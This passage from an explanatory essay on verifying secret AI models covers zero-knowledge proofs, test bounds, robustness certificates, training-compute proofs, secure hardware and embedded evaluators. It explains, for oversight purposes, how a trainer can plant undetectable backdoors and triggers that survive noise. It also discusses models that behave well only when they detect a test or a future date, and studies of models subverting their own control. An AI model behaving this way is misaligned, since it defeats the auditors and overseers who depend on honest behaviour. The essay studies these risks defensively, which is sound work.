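| 300 | 1 in 100 | 10,000 | 46 minutes |
| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 | 8 hours |
| 30,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 100 | 3 days |
| 3,000,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 | 320 days |

The last column assumes 1,024-token requests at FlashProve's top speed of 111 tokens a second, and leaves out proving that each reply passed. Many GPUs could share the proving, so for the bottom row, finding three million fresh cases and judging the replies would probably be harder.

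The calculation also assumes that the test cases resemble real use. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) give the example of a self-driving car that covers a million miles without its test driver having to intervene. They conclude that its failure rate is probably below one in a million miles. This is a little too confident, since a car that failed once per million miles on average would still have a clean record about 37% of the time. Their main concern is that the roads may change. If people start to drive more aggressively around autonomous cars as they get used to them, the test record no longer reflects real conditions.

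The bound gives little assurance against an attacker, who changes the conditions on purpose to find failures. Han's random sampling of nearby inputs has the same limitation. Dalrymple and colleagues note that users found ways around ChatGPT's precautions within a day of its release, despite months of evaluation. South and colleagues allow for tests that change as they go, such as red teaming, in which people try to provoke bad behaviour. An owner can prove the results of these tests too, but the cases are not a random sample, so a clean result shows only that these particular testers found no failures.

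Dalrymple and colleagues also worry about a model that behaves well because it has detected signs of a test. An auditor can make the test harder to detect by drawing its cases from real customers' requests. This would not help if the model's behaviour depended on something no current request contains, such as a date next year.

### What a guarantee for every nearby input leaves out

A PANDA proof of local robustness has no sampling error because it covers every input near a chosen point, including the ones an attacker would look for. But the model can still give the same wrong answer for all of those inputs.

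*Position* (Cullen, Montague and colleagues, 2025) points out that this matters when an attacker has already altered the input. Suppose someone changes a scan so that a model calls a tumour benign. The altered scan can still have a valid robustness certificate, which guarantees that the model will call similar scans benign too. The certificate guarantees a minimum distance to any input that gets a different answer, and here the different answer is the right one. In the paper's extreme example, a classifier that gives every input the same answer has a certificate for every input but is useless.

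A certificate also covers only the kind of change that its distance metric measures. Methods that limit how much each pixel may change usually don't cover a small rotation of the picture, because rotation can change many pixels a lot. Cullen and colleagues conclude that the only reliable information such methods now provide is the absence of a certificate. Even the absence seems unreliable for a method like CROWN, which fails to certify some robust models.

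Some researchers aim for a global version, which doesn't depend on chosen points:

$$\forall x_1,x_2:\ \lVert x_1-x_2\rVert\le\varepsilon\;\Rightarrow\; F(x_1)=F(x_2)\ \text{ or the model abstains on one of them}$$

In this formula, F(x) is the model's answer to x. The model has to decline to answer near the border between two classes, which lets the guarantee cover every possible input. The classifier that always gives the same answer also satisfies this condition. Neither version covers harmful advice or deception, and someone has to define those before an owner can prove that a chatbot avoids them.

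### Can anyone specify "safe" for a general model?

Society expects aircraft and nuclear power plants to meet far higher safety standards than testing alone can establish. Dalrymple and colleagues argue that dangerous AI systems should meet standards at least as strict, so developers of powerful AI will need more than testing. Their proposal, guaranteed safe AI, has three parts. A world model describes mathematically how the system's outputs affect the world, a safety specification describes which effects are acceptable, and a verifier produces a proof or a numerical bound that the system meets the specification according to the world model.

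The scheme needs a world model because harm happens outside the AI system. A condition on a request and a reply can limit what a chatbot writes, but whether its medical advice hurts anyone depends on the patient. A zero-knowledge proof could hide the weights in such a scheme, but it would be part of the verifier and could not make up for a bad world model. Dalrymple and colleagues calculate that if the world model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a guarantee over n steps holds in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. With a 0.1% chance of error per step, a flawless proof assures only a 37% chance of safety over 1,000 steps.

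They acknowledge that the specification is hard to write. Specifying that a chatbot never gives harmful advice would require a very detailed world model. The specification could instead require that the chatbot never gives advice it "believes" to be harmful, but then the verifier needs a reliable way to read a model's beliefs. People also disagree about what counts as harm in borderline cases. A measurable substitute, such as a low danger score from a classifier, may match human judgement well until someone optimises for the score, as a dishonest provider could.

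Engineers already routinely write such specifications for narrower systems, for example that a robot must not collide with anything. Dalrymple and colleagues add that a whole system can be easier to specify than its parts. For example, it's possible to define what it means for a car to drive safely, even though nobody can define exactly which images show a pedestrian. They also suggest conservative specifications, which rule out some safe behaviour to exclude dangerous behaviour.

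Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a widely used software-testing tool, disputes much of this in a talk called *Formal Verification is Overrated*. Hatfield-Dodds objects that even a small language model has far more parameters than verification tools can usefully handle, and that even with a world model and a specification, someone still has to show that the world model matches reality. Hatfield-Dodds would rather people ask directly what could go wrong and why. The talk also criticizes, as overreach, a proposal that machines for making DNA should have to prove that each sequence is safe for humans. Hatfield-Dodds thinks doing so would take something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology.

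Nora Ammann, a co-author of the 2024 proposal, argues in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* that a world model has to be correct but not exact. For example, "the temperature stays below 50 degrees" can be true, and enough for safety, even if nobody can predict the exact temperature. For DNA synthesis, Ammann suggests checking whether any of a virus's proteins could let the virus enter a human cell, and refusing to make the sequence if so. This would also block some useful gene therapies, but nobody would have to simulate a human body.

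Steve Omohundro, who co-wrote the DNA proposal, replied in a comment on the same essay that it was never meant to judge safety automatically. A biosafety board would list the permitted sequences, and the machine would have to prove only that it kept to the list. That is far more feasible than proving safety, because the board has already decided what is safe.

The two sides disagree less about general chatbots than their tone suggests. Ammann doesn't consider the approach promising for chatbots, because natural language is so open that "formally specifying safety seems intractable". The approach suits well-understood problems such as running an electricity grid. Another commenter, apparently Hatfield-Dodds, complains that advocates point to closed domains to argue that guarantees are feasible, and to near-future general AI to argue that they are necessary. This seems the strongest objection.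 A specification for an electricity grid may be very valuable, but it doesn't help a regulator decide whether a general-purpose assistant is safe.

Later assessments mostly fit this division. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) states that current methods can't give strong assurance about the behaviour of the most advanced systems, though further work might. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) makes a more modest case for verification, arguing that securing only the parts of a system that people can define formally still removes many of the ways an AI agent could exploit it.

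Dalrymple's research programme at ARIA, a British government funding agency, has also moved towards software. ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) says AI was improving too fast for it to make sense to fund a team to build specialised AI for the programme. Dalrymple's leading idea for a demonstration was a formally verified firewall. In *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's revised plan from May 2026, Ammann adds that countries have become less likely to agree to deploy powerful AI only behind verified "gatekeepers". Neither document gives the difficulty of specifying safety as a reason for the change, but the plan warns that as AI takes over the work of proving, trust will concentrate in the specifications and assumptions, which people still have to check.

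Some theorists think the limits are permanent. Young, in *On the Computational, Informational, and Physical Foundations for AI Safety*, argues that specifying correct behaviour through software, data and rules faces fundamental as well as practical barriers. According to *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026), no algorithm can decide for every fully general system whether it is safe, for the same reason that none can decide for every program whether it will eventually stop. *Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity* (2026) and *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (2026) reach related conclusions about what any sound method can certify.

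These theorems matter less to someone who already holds an accepted proof, because they imply that some safe systems will never get a certificate, not that existing certificates are false. They also apply mainly to systems that can run and change without limit. A fixed chatbot with a maximum length for requests and replies has a finite number of possible inputs, so in principle someone could check them all. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and requests of 1,000 tokens, there are 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ possible inputs, which is too many to check in practice.

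### Flaws that no efficient test can find

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves, under standard cryptographic assumptions, that whoever trains a classifier can hide a flaw that no efficient test will find. In some simple kinds of model, this is true even if the tester can read all the weights.

A clean test record therefore can't rule out such a flaw, even if the auditor drew the cases after the owner committed. The 3/n bound still holds, because the inputs that trigger the flaw are extremely rare in ordinary use, but it offers no protection against a person who knows how to produce them.

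A sound proof that a model gives the same answer throughout a region of inputs does better, because no such proof can exist if a slight change to an input within that region triggers the flaw. But for these kinds of model, any efficient and sound method must fail to certify nearly all the honest versions. Otherwise, because it would have to reject the flawed versions, anyone could run it to tell the two apart, which the theorem rules out. The owner of an honest model may therefore be unable to prove that it is robust, and the verifier can't treat the missing proof as evidence of a flaw. A proof of some other property, such as a low error rate, doesn't address the flaw.

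Goldwasser and colleagues discuss verifying the training as a partial remedy. The owner proves that it ran a standard training procedure correctly, using random numbers that the verifier supplied or that the two generated together. This works if the owner contributes only computing power. It is much harder to apply to a developer who also contributes expertise, as developers of large models do, because someone who designs the training procedure or selects the data has other places to hide a flaw.

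Disabling a flaw may be easier than finding it. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (2026) cites a 2025 paper by Goldwasser and others on removing backdoors without detecting them. The 2022 paper considered adding random noise to each input before the model sees it, which can stop a small trigger from working. An owner could make this step part of the committed computation and prove that it took place. But the noise has to be larger than the trigger, and a dishonest trainer who knows how much noise to expect can prepare a trigger that survives it.

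## Is that disclosure enough for oversight?

Even an inspector who can read the weights may miss a deliberately planted flaw. Most failures are easier to find, and whether an overseer finds them depends partly on how much the owner must disclose. Disclosing only that a given model meets a given specification is enough for some of an overseer's work but of little use for the rest.

### What overseers have to do

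Overseers check whether companies follow rules. They also look for problems nobody has thought of, explain incidents and order remedies. They could do all of this with the insurance company from the earlier examples.

Proofs are best suited to checking whether a model meets a rule. If the rule is that the model may get at most 5% of a fresh set of claims wrong, the auditor needs only a yes or no and doesn't have to see the weights.

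Problems the auditor didn't anticipate are much harder to find from proof results alone. Suppose a data-entry fault makes the model reject most claims from people with an apostrophe in their surname. The auditor has asked for proofs about the overall error rate and the gap between men and women, and the model passes both. An auditor who could read the individual decisions might sort the rejected claims and notice how many came from people with names like O'Brien, but the two passes give no reason to check for apostrophes.

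After an incident, a proof of inference can show that the certified model, not a substitute, rejected a particular claim, but it can't show why. To find out, an investigator would want to change details of the claim one at a time, examine the training data and read what staff wrote about earlier complaints. The commitment still helps, because the investigator can use it to check that the model the company hands over is the one it was using at the time.

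A failed audit also doesn't show which remedy is needed, such as better training data, a human check on every rejection, or withdrawal of the model. But once the regulator chooses a remedy with a measurable target, the company can prove that its new model meets that target.

### Lending rules and model identity

A yes-or-no answer is most useful when the rule is precise and the parties don't trust each other. Bank supervision comes close to this. Uddin and colleagues write that US banks usually send examiners validation reports, test results and sometimes the model's weights and customer data. Preparing and reviewing these files can take about three months, and anyone who receives them could leak them.

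Their alternative is to prove figures such as the demographic-parity gap, the difference between two groups' approval rates:

$$\text{gap}=\big|\Pr(\text{approved}\mid A)-\Pr(\text{approved}\mid B)\big|$$

If a bank approves 72% of applicants in group A and 68% in group B, the gap is four percentage points. In the test on 2022 mortgage applications, the proved gap was within 0.3 points of the true gap in the full held-out data. Each of the 32 proofs took under four seconds. Uddin and colleagues also proved the model's calibration error, which measures how far its stated probabilities differ from what happens. Those proofs took about 15 seconds each.

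Examiners still have to allow for sampling error. Suppose the limit is five points and the sample contains 16,384 applicants from each group, of whom the bank approves about 70%. The standard error is then about half a point, so an examiner who wants 95% confidence that the true gap is below the limit should accept a measured gap of at most about 4.1 points.

This is good evidence that cryptography can handle a lending rule, but not that it can replace an examiner. Uddin and colleagues drew nine requirements from 2011 guidance by two US bank regulators and built proofs for two of them. One of the remaining seven requires someone independent of the developers to validate the model. Their design would have the validator sign digitally, but a signature shows only who signed, not how independent or careful that person was. The design also calls for an unpredictable source to select the test cases,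 which would stop a bank from preparing for particular ones, but the demonstration used a fixed public string.

The gap is also a limited measure. A bank could close it by approving unsuitable applicants from one group at random, or by discouraging people from applying. An examiner would need several measures and would probably have to read some complaints.

Zero-knowledge proofs are better suited to verifying a model's identity. The proof shows that the model answering users is the one evaluators tested, which is nearly all an overseer needs to know about identity. *AViD Workshop 2026* describes proving a model's version as technically tractable and commercially useful, partly because developers want to detect tampering by insiders. FlashProve already proves identity for short replies from a very large model.

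### Limits on training

Trust is lowest between rival states. If two governments agreed to limit the computation used to train a model, neither would want to show the other its laboratories' designs. Even domestic rules currently depend on developers' own reports. The EU's AI Act, for example, presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, but Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues point out that nobody has a technical means of checking the count.

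Their proposed system, whose treatment of rounding came up earlier, would let a developer prove that it kept to such a limit. Before training, the developer publishes a commitment to a private description of the procedure, the dataset and the starting weights:

$$h=H\big(H(\text{procedure})\,\|\,R(\text{data})\,\|\,R(\theta_0)\big)$$

Here H is a hash function, R is a Merkle root, θ₀ is the starting weights and ∥ denotes concatenation. At every training step, the developer publishes hashes of intermediate results. Devices the auditor has installed on the network cables also hash the traffic between machines. Without these devices, a developer could publish a consistent record of a training run that never took place.

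The auditor then challenges the developer about randomly chosen steps. The developer repeats the relevant calculations and proves that they match both the published hashes and the committed procedure. If at least 1% of the numbers in a result are wrong, 4,605 random checks miss them all with a probability of only about

$$0.99^{4605}\approx 10^{-20}$$

The proof for each step also updates a running total of the computation so far:

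$$F_t=F_{t-1}+F_{\text{step}},\qquad F_t\le F_{\max}$$

If each step takes 4 × 10¹⁹ operations and the limit is 10²⁵, the developer can't produce a valid proof after step 250,000. The auditor learns the limit, the number of layers and the approximate size of the model, but not the rest of the architecture.

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate that all this would add 2 to 10% to the cost of training a model with 405 billion parameters, or $2 million to $10 million for a $100 million run. By contrast, they report that *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) puts the overhead of zero-knowledge proofs of training at about 500,000 times.

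The higher figure describes existing methods, which put the entire computation through the proof system. The lower one covers only the extra burden on training, mainly from forcing GPUs to work in a fixed order, and leaves out the proofs themselves. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate that the proofs would take a fraction of a percent of the training budget, but only if most challenges are small. By their figures, the proof for one complete step would take 1,024 GPUs about seven hours. A hundred such proofs would take about a month and would have only about a 63% chance of catching a developer who cheated in 1% of the steps.

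The estimate of 36 months to a deployable proof of concept also depends on solving 13 open problems. The riskiest is proving backpropagation, the calculation that determines how to adjust each weight. Nobody has yet produced a zero-knowledge proof of it for a complete language model in the arithmetic GPUs use, and Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues say a fundamental obstacle there would force them to redesign the protocol. Another problem is matching the traffic on the cables to the numbers in the model. A third is making the attention layers' part of backpropagation repeatable without slowing it too much. The target is a slowdown of under 5%, but it is currently 23 to 82%.

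The design also leaves out mixture-of-experts models, reinforcement learning and training across several data centres. Developers rely heavily on all three for their largest models, so a treaty that used only the basic design would miss much of what it was meant to limit.

A proof about a declared training run also can't rule out a secret run elsewhere. Arms-control agreements handle this with several kinds of evidence. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues cite nuclear safeguards, which combine accounts of nuclear material with inspections and environmental samples. They contrast these with the Biological Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1975 and has never had a verification system. Baker and colleagues likewise consider many methods for AI, including sensors, network taps and whistleblower programmes.

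### Checking a warhead without seeing it

Nuclear disarmament offers a precedent for accepting a yes-or-no answer about a secret object. Inspectors may need to confirm that an object due for dismantling is a real warhead without learning its design. In *A zero-knowledge protocol for nuclear warhead verification* (2014), Alexander Glaser, Boaz Barak and Robert Goldston proposed comparing the object with a reference warhead by sending neutrons through both.

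The host country secretly preloads each neutron detector with a count chosen so that a genuine warhead should bring every detector to about the same total. If a genuine warhead lets through about 300 neutrons at one position and 550 at another, the host preloads those detectors with about 700 and 450, so both finish near 1,000. Because the totals match, the inspector learns nothing about the genuine warhead's shape.

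A fake that lets through 450 neutrons at the first position would produce a reading of 1,150 instead of 1,000, a difference far larger than the random variation of about 32. The host might try to hide it by preloading 550 for the fake. To prevent this, the inspector decides at random which of two preloaded sets of detectors goes behind the reference warhead and which behind the object under test. If the set meant for the fake goes behind the reference warhead, the readings become 850 for the reference and 1,150 for the fake, which exposes the cheating. As in Schnorr's protocol, the host has to commit to the preloads before the inspector chooses.

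The precedent shows how a state might let a rival verify a claim about one of its most closely guarded secrets. However, the protocol shows only that two objects match, so the inspector still needs a genuine reference warhead, perhaps one taken at random from a deployed missile. The equivalent for AI is a proof that the model in service matches the one evaluators tested, which still requires someone to do the testing. AI evaluators also have a harder job than disarmament inspectors, because they have to judge how a model will behave with millions of users.

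### What evaluators get to see now

In *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024), Casper and colleagues argued that auditors need more than the ability to send a model requests and read its replies. Tests limited to this can mislead, don't let the auditor study parts of a system separately, and offer little help in fixing what goes wrong. With access to the weights, an auditor can search for attacks more efficiently, examine the model's internal workings and retrain it to reveal abilities it doesn't normally show. Casper and colleagues also wanted auditors to see training data, documentation and the results of internal tests.

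A zero-knowledge audit can give an auditor even less than black-box access. It proves which model the owner tested, but an auditor who receives only a score can't follow up on a strange reply with another question.

Later experience supports the case for deeper access. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a finished model could not have caught recent incidents, including one involving the AI platform Hugging Face, because these arose much earlier in development. A model may also be dangerous while only the company's own staff are using it. Safety also depends heavily on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every place it runs a model. A proof about the released weights would cover none of this. Apollo Research has an interest here because it wants to be an embedded evaluator, but its point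 about timing holds regardless.

Evaluators already use evidence that would be hard to reduce to a specification. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, the nonprofit evaluator METR got access to the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, including the models' unedited reasoning. When METR reviewed one of Anthropic's risk reports, it read a draft of an internal review and five passages missing from the report's public version, and received answers to more than two dozen questions, according to its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*.

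In October 2026, Anthropic gave a METR team access similar to an employee's. *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reports that the team has six members and that Anthropic can't veto their conclusions, although it can require narrow redactions. According to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), the company can't publish some safety evidence because it is commercially sensitive or would help malicious people, which is the same reason others give for using zero-knowledge proofs. Anthropic therefore shows a few people much more than a zero-knowledge proof would show everyone.

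OpenAI's version is narrower. *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (OpenAI, November 2026) names Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire as assessors, each with an agreed scope. According to *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (Apollo Research, 2026), six Apollo staff will spend four months investigating whether models try to subvert their own alignment or control, or that of their successors. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of whether OpenAI's internal tests capture behaviour such as deception and manipulation.

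OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised "employee level" access, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) finds the pilot much more restrictive. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors but agrees that the pilot falls short of the promise. Transluce's task still shows what a proof would miss. A company can prove that its model passed an internal test for deception, but someone has to examine the test to find out whether it detects deception.

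These arrangements are voluntary, whereas the European Commission has legal powers over providers of general-purpose models. Under the AI Act, it can demand documents and information. If these aren't enough to assess compliance, or if it needs to investigate a systemic risk, it can evaluate the model itself and request access through an interface or other technical means, including source code. It can also require a provider to reduce a risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model, and it can fine a provider that refuses access. The Commission has been able to enforce these rules since August 2026. A zero-knowledge proof could be useful evidence, but it would be a mistake for the Commission to give up its power to investigate further in exchange for one.

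Evaluators and proofs can also support each other. If an evaluator with deep access signs the model's commitment, the public doesn't have to take the company's word that it has kept the same model since the evaluator left.

### Secure hardware, recomputation and supervised access

An overseer who wants a secret model checked has other options, and the most developed is secure hardware. Some processors can run a program in an isolated area of memory that even the computer's operator can't read. The processor measures the program by hashing its initial code and settings, then signs the result with a built-in key. Bicakci (2026), in *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model*, describes what the verifier checks:

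- that the signature traces back to the processor's manufacturer
- that the hash matches an approved program
- that the report includes a random number the verifier has just supplied, so that nobody can reuse an old report.

In Bicakci's example, a public agency uses a language model to help score grant proposals. Applicants who saw the model could tailor their proposals to it, but a rejected applicant may want evidence that the agency used the approved model and scoring rules. Secure hardware can provide this evidence, but Bicakci stresses that it doesn't show that the score was fair. A proof of inference has the same limitation.

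Programs on secure hardware run at close to normal speed, but the verifier has to trust the manufacturer, the people who manage its keys and the physical security of the machine. Uddin and colleagues mention Foreshadow and Plundervolt, two attacks that broke the protections of Intel's secure hardware. *AViD Workshop 2026* adds that current versions usually can't run the largest models, whose weights take up several terabytes.

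A simpler method is recomputation, in which someone runs the model again on a sample of recorded requests and compares the replies. If the regulator owns the second machine, it can read everything on it, including the company's weights and perhaps its customers' conversations. If the company owns the machine, the regulator can't be sure what program it ran. Rounding can also make the replies differ even when the company is honest, though researchers have built a prototype that deals with this.

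| Method | What the overseer sees | Whom the overseer must trust | Whom the owner must trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-knowledge proof | the public statement | whoever checked the circuit and the verifying software | whoever wrote the proving software |
| Secure hardware | the approved program's output | the chip's maker and whoever guards the machine | the chip's maker and whoever wrote the approved program |
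| Recomputation by the overseer | weights, requests and replies | nobody else for the calculation itself | the overseer |
| Recomputation by a third party | whether the replies match | the third party | the third party |
| Supervised access | models, documents and staff, within an agreed scope | the company, not to hide things outside that scope | the evaluators |

With supervised access, the public also has to trust the evaluators, because it can't repeat their work.

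For a regulator and a company in the same country, secure hardware is often the more sensible choice today. It costs far less to run than a proof, and it can hide both the model from the auditor and the auditor's test cases from the company. Rival states have more reason to prefer proofs, because one of them may have influence over the chip's manufacturer, and a state that controls the data centre can take its time attacking the hardware. *AViD Workshop 2026* considers secure hardware inadequate on its own against such an opponent and recommends adding outside measurements, such as sensors that record power use. The sensors' readings are coarse, which limits how much they reveal about the owner's secrets.

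### How close these methods are to use

*Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) rates 20 ways of governing AI models in use. It rates secure hardware "near-term", about two to three years away, and the main obstacle is that providers haven't built it into their services. It places zero-knowledge proofs of inference in the category requiring more research, roughly five to ten years away. None of the major providers surveyed offered such proofs, and Ansari says their cost for the largest models is orders of magnitude too high for commercial use.

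The evidence about providers dates from May 2026, before Anthropic released FlashProve. If customers challenged one reply in 1,000, this prototype would add less than 10% to the provider's GPU costs. The estimate of five to ten years therefore looks too long for spot checks on which model answered, although FlashProve still handles only short exchanges. The estimate may be too short for proofs that a large model behaves well across a whole region of inputs, since PANDA has handled only far smaller networks.

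Ansari also assesses how well each of the 20 methods would withstand different opponents, and finds none adequate against a highly capable state that runs the model itself. For zero-knowledge proofs, this is probably because no deployable system exists, since a sound proof works equally well against a company and a government with the same computing power. But better cryptography wouldn't stop a government from refusing to take part or running another model in secret.

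### Who writes the specification, and what follows a failed proof?

AI developers often have a large say in what outsiders test. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* that OpenAI published four areas and seven principles for its assessors, including time to fix problems before publication. Developers' advice is valuable because they know their systems best. But a developer that also writes the specification for a zero-knowledge proof can choose one that its model already meets, and the verifier can't check anything else.

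Small technical choices, such as how the data is cleaned, can matter as much as the rule itself. In Uddin and colleagues' mortgage data, the software read a special code as an ordinary number, and the resulting extreme value distorted both the proofs and the fairness gap. The researchers cleaned the data and published the exact procedure. A bank that could choose its own procedure might drop the applicants who widen the gap and then correctly prove that the gap among the rest is small.

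The regulator should therefore set the rule, the limit and the data-cleaning method, and someone independent of the owner should draw the test cases after the owner commits to a model. The owner can comment on whether a proof is feasible but shouldn't be able to change the specification after seeing the result. If the regulator changes the specification, both versions should stay public so everyone can see, for example, whether the limit rose from 5% to 6% just after a model failed. The commitment makes later changes easier to apply, because the owner can prove a new condition about the same model.

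Apollo Research negotiated the right to explain publicly the conditions and limits of its work at OpenAI. Auditors who rely on proofs need a similar right to publish which requested specifications the owner declined to prove. A refusal can reveal something about the model, but if the owner can keep refusals secret, the public will see only the successful proofs.

A missing proof doesn't necessarily mean that the model broke the rule. The software may have failed, or the method may be unable to certify a true claim. For a test on a fixed list of cases, the regulator can separate these possibilities by requiring the owner to prove one of two statements:

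$$\text{errors}\le t\qquad\text{or}\qquad\text{errors}>t$$

Exactly one of the two statements is true, and an owner with working software can prove it. An owner who proves neither by the deadline has broken a duty to respond, and the regulator can act on that without knowing which statement is true. This doesn't work for robustness certificates, because a model may be robust without anyone being able to prove it.

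Training proofs need more tolerance for mismatches. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate that hardware faults silently corrupt 100 to 1,000 calculations in a run the size of Llama 3.1 405B's. A single fault looks the same as deliberate tampering, so it would be reckless to treat one mismatch as a treaty violation. A better first response is to repeat the calculation under supervision and check more steps nearby. If the mismatches continue, inspectors should get access to the machines, and the developer should pause the run until the mismatches are explained.

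To investigate a failed proof about a deployed model, the regulator needs the model itself. Tang proposes that developers deposit an exact copy of each deployed model in escrow and reveal it on an agreed schedule, for example once public models are ahead of it on every risk that evaluators track. A failed or missing proof could also be a reason to open the deposit, but only to inspectors. The developer would also have to deposit the commitment's random bits so that inspectors could check the copy against the commitment. A mismatch would be evidence of a serious breach, even before inspectors ran any tests.
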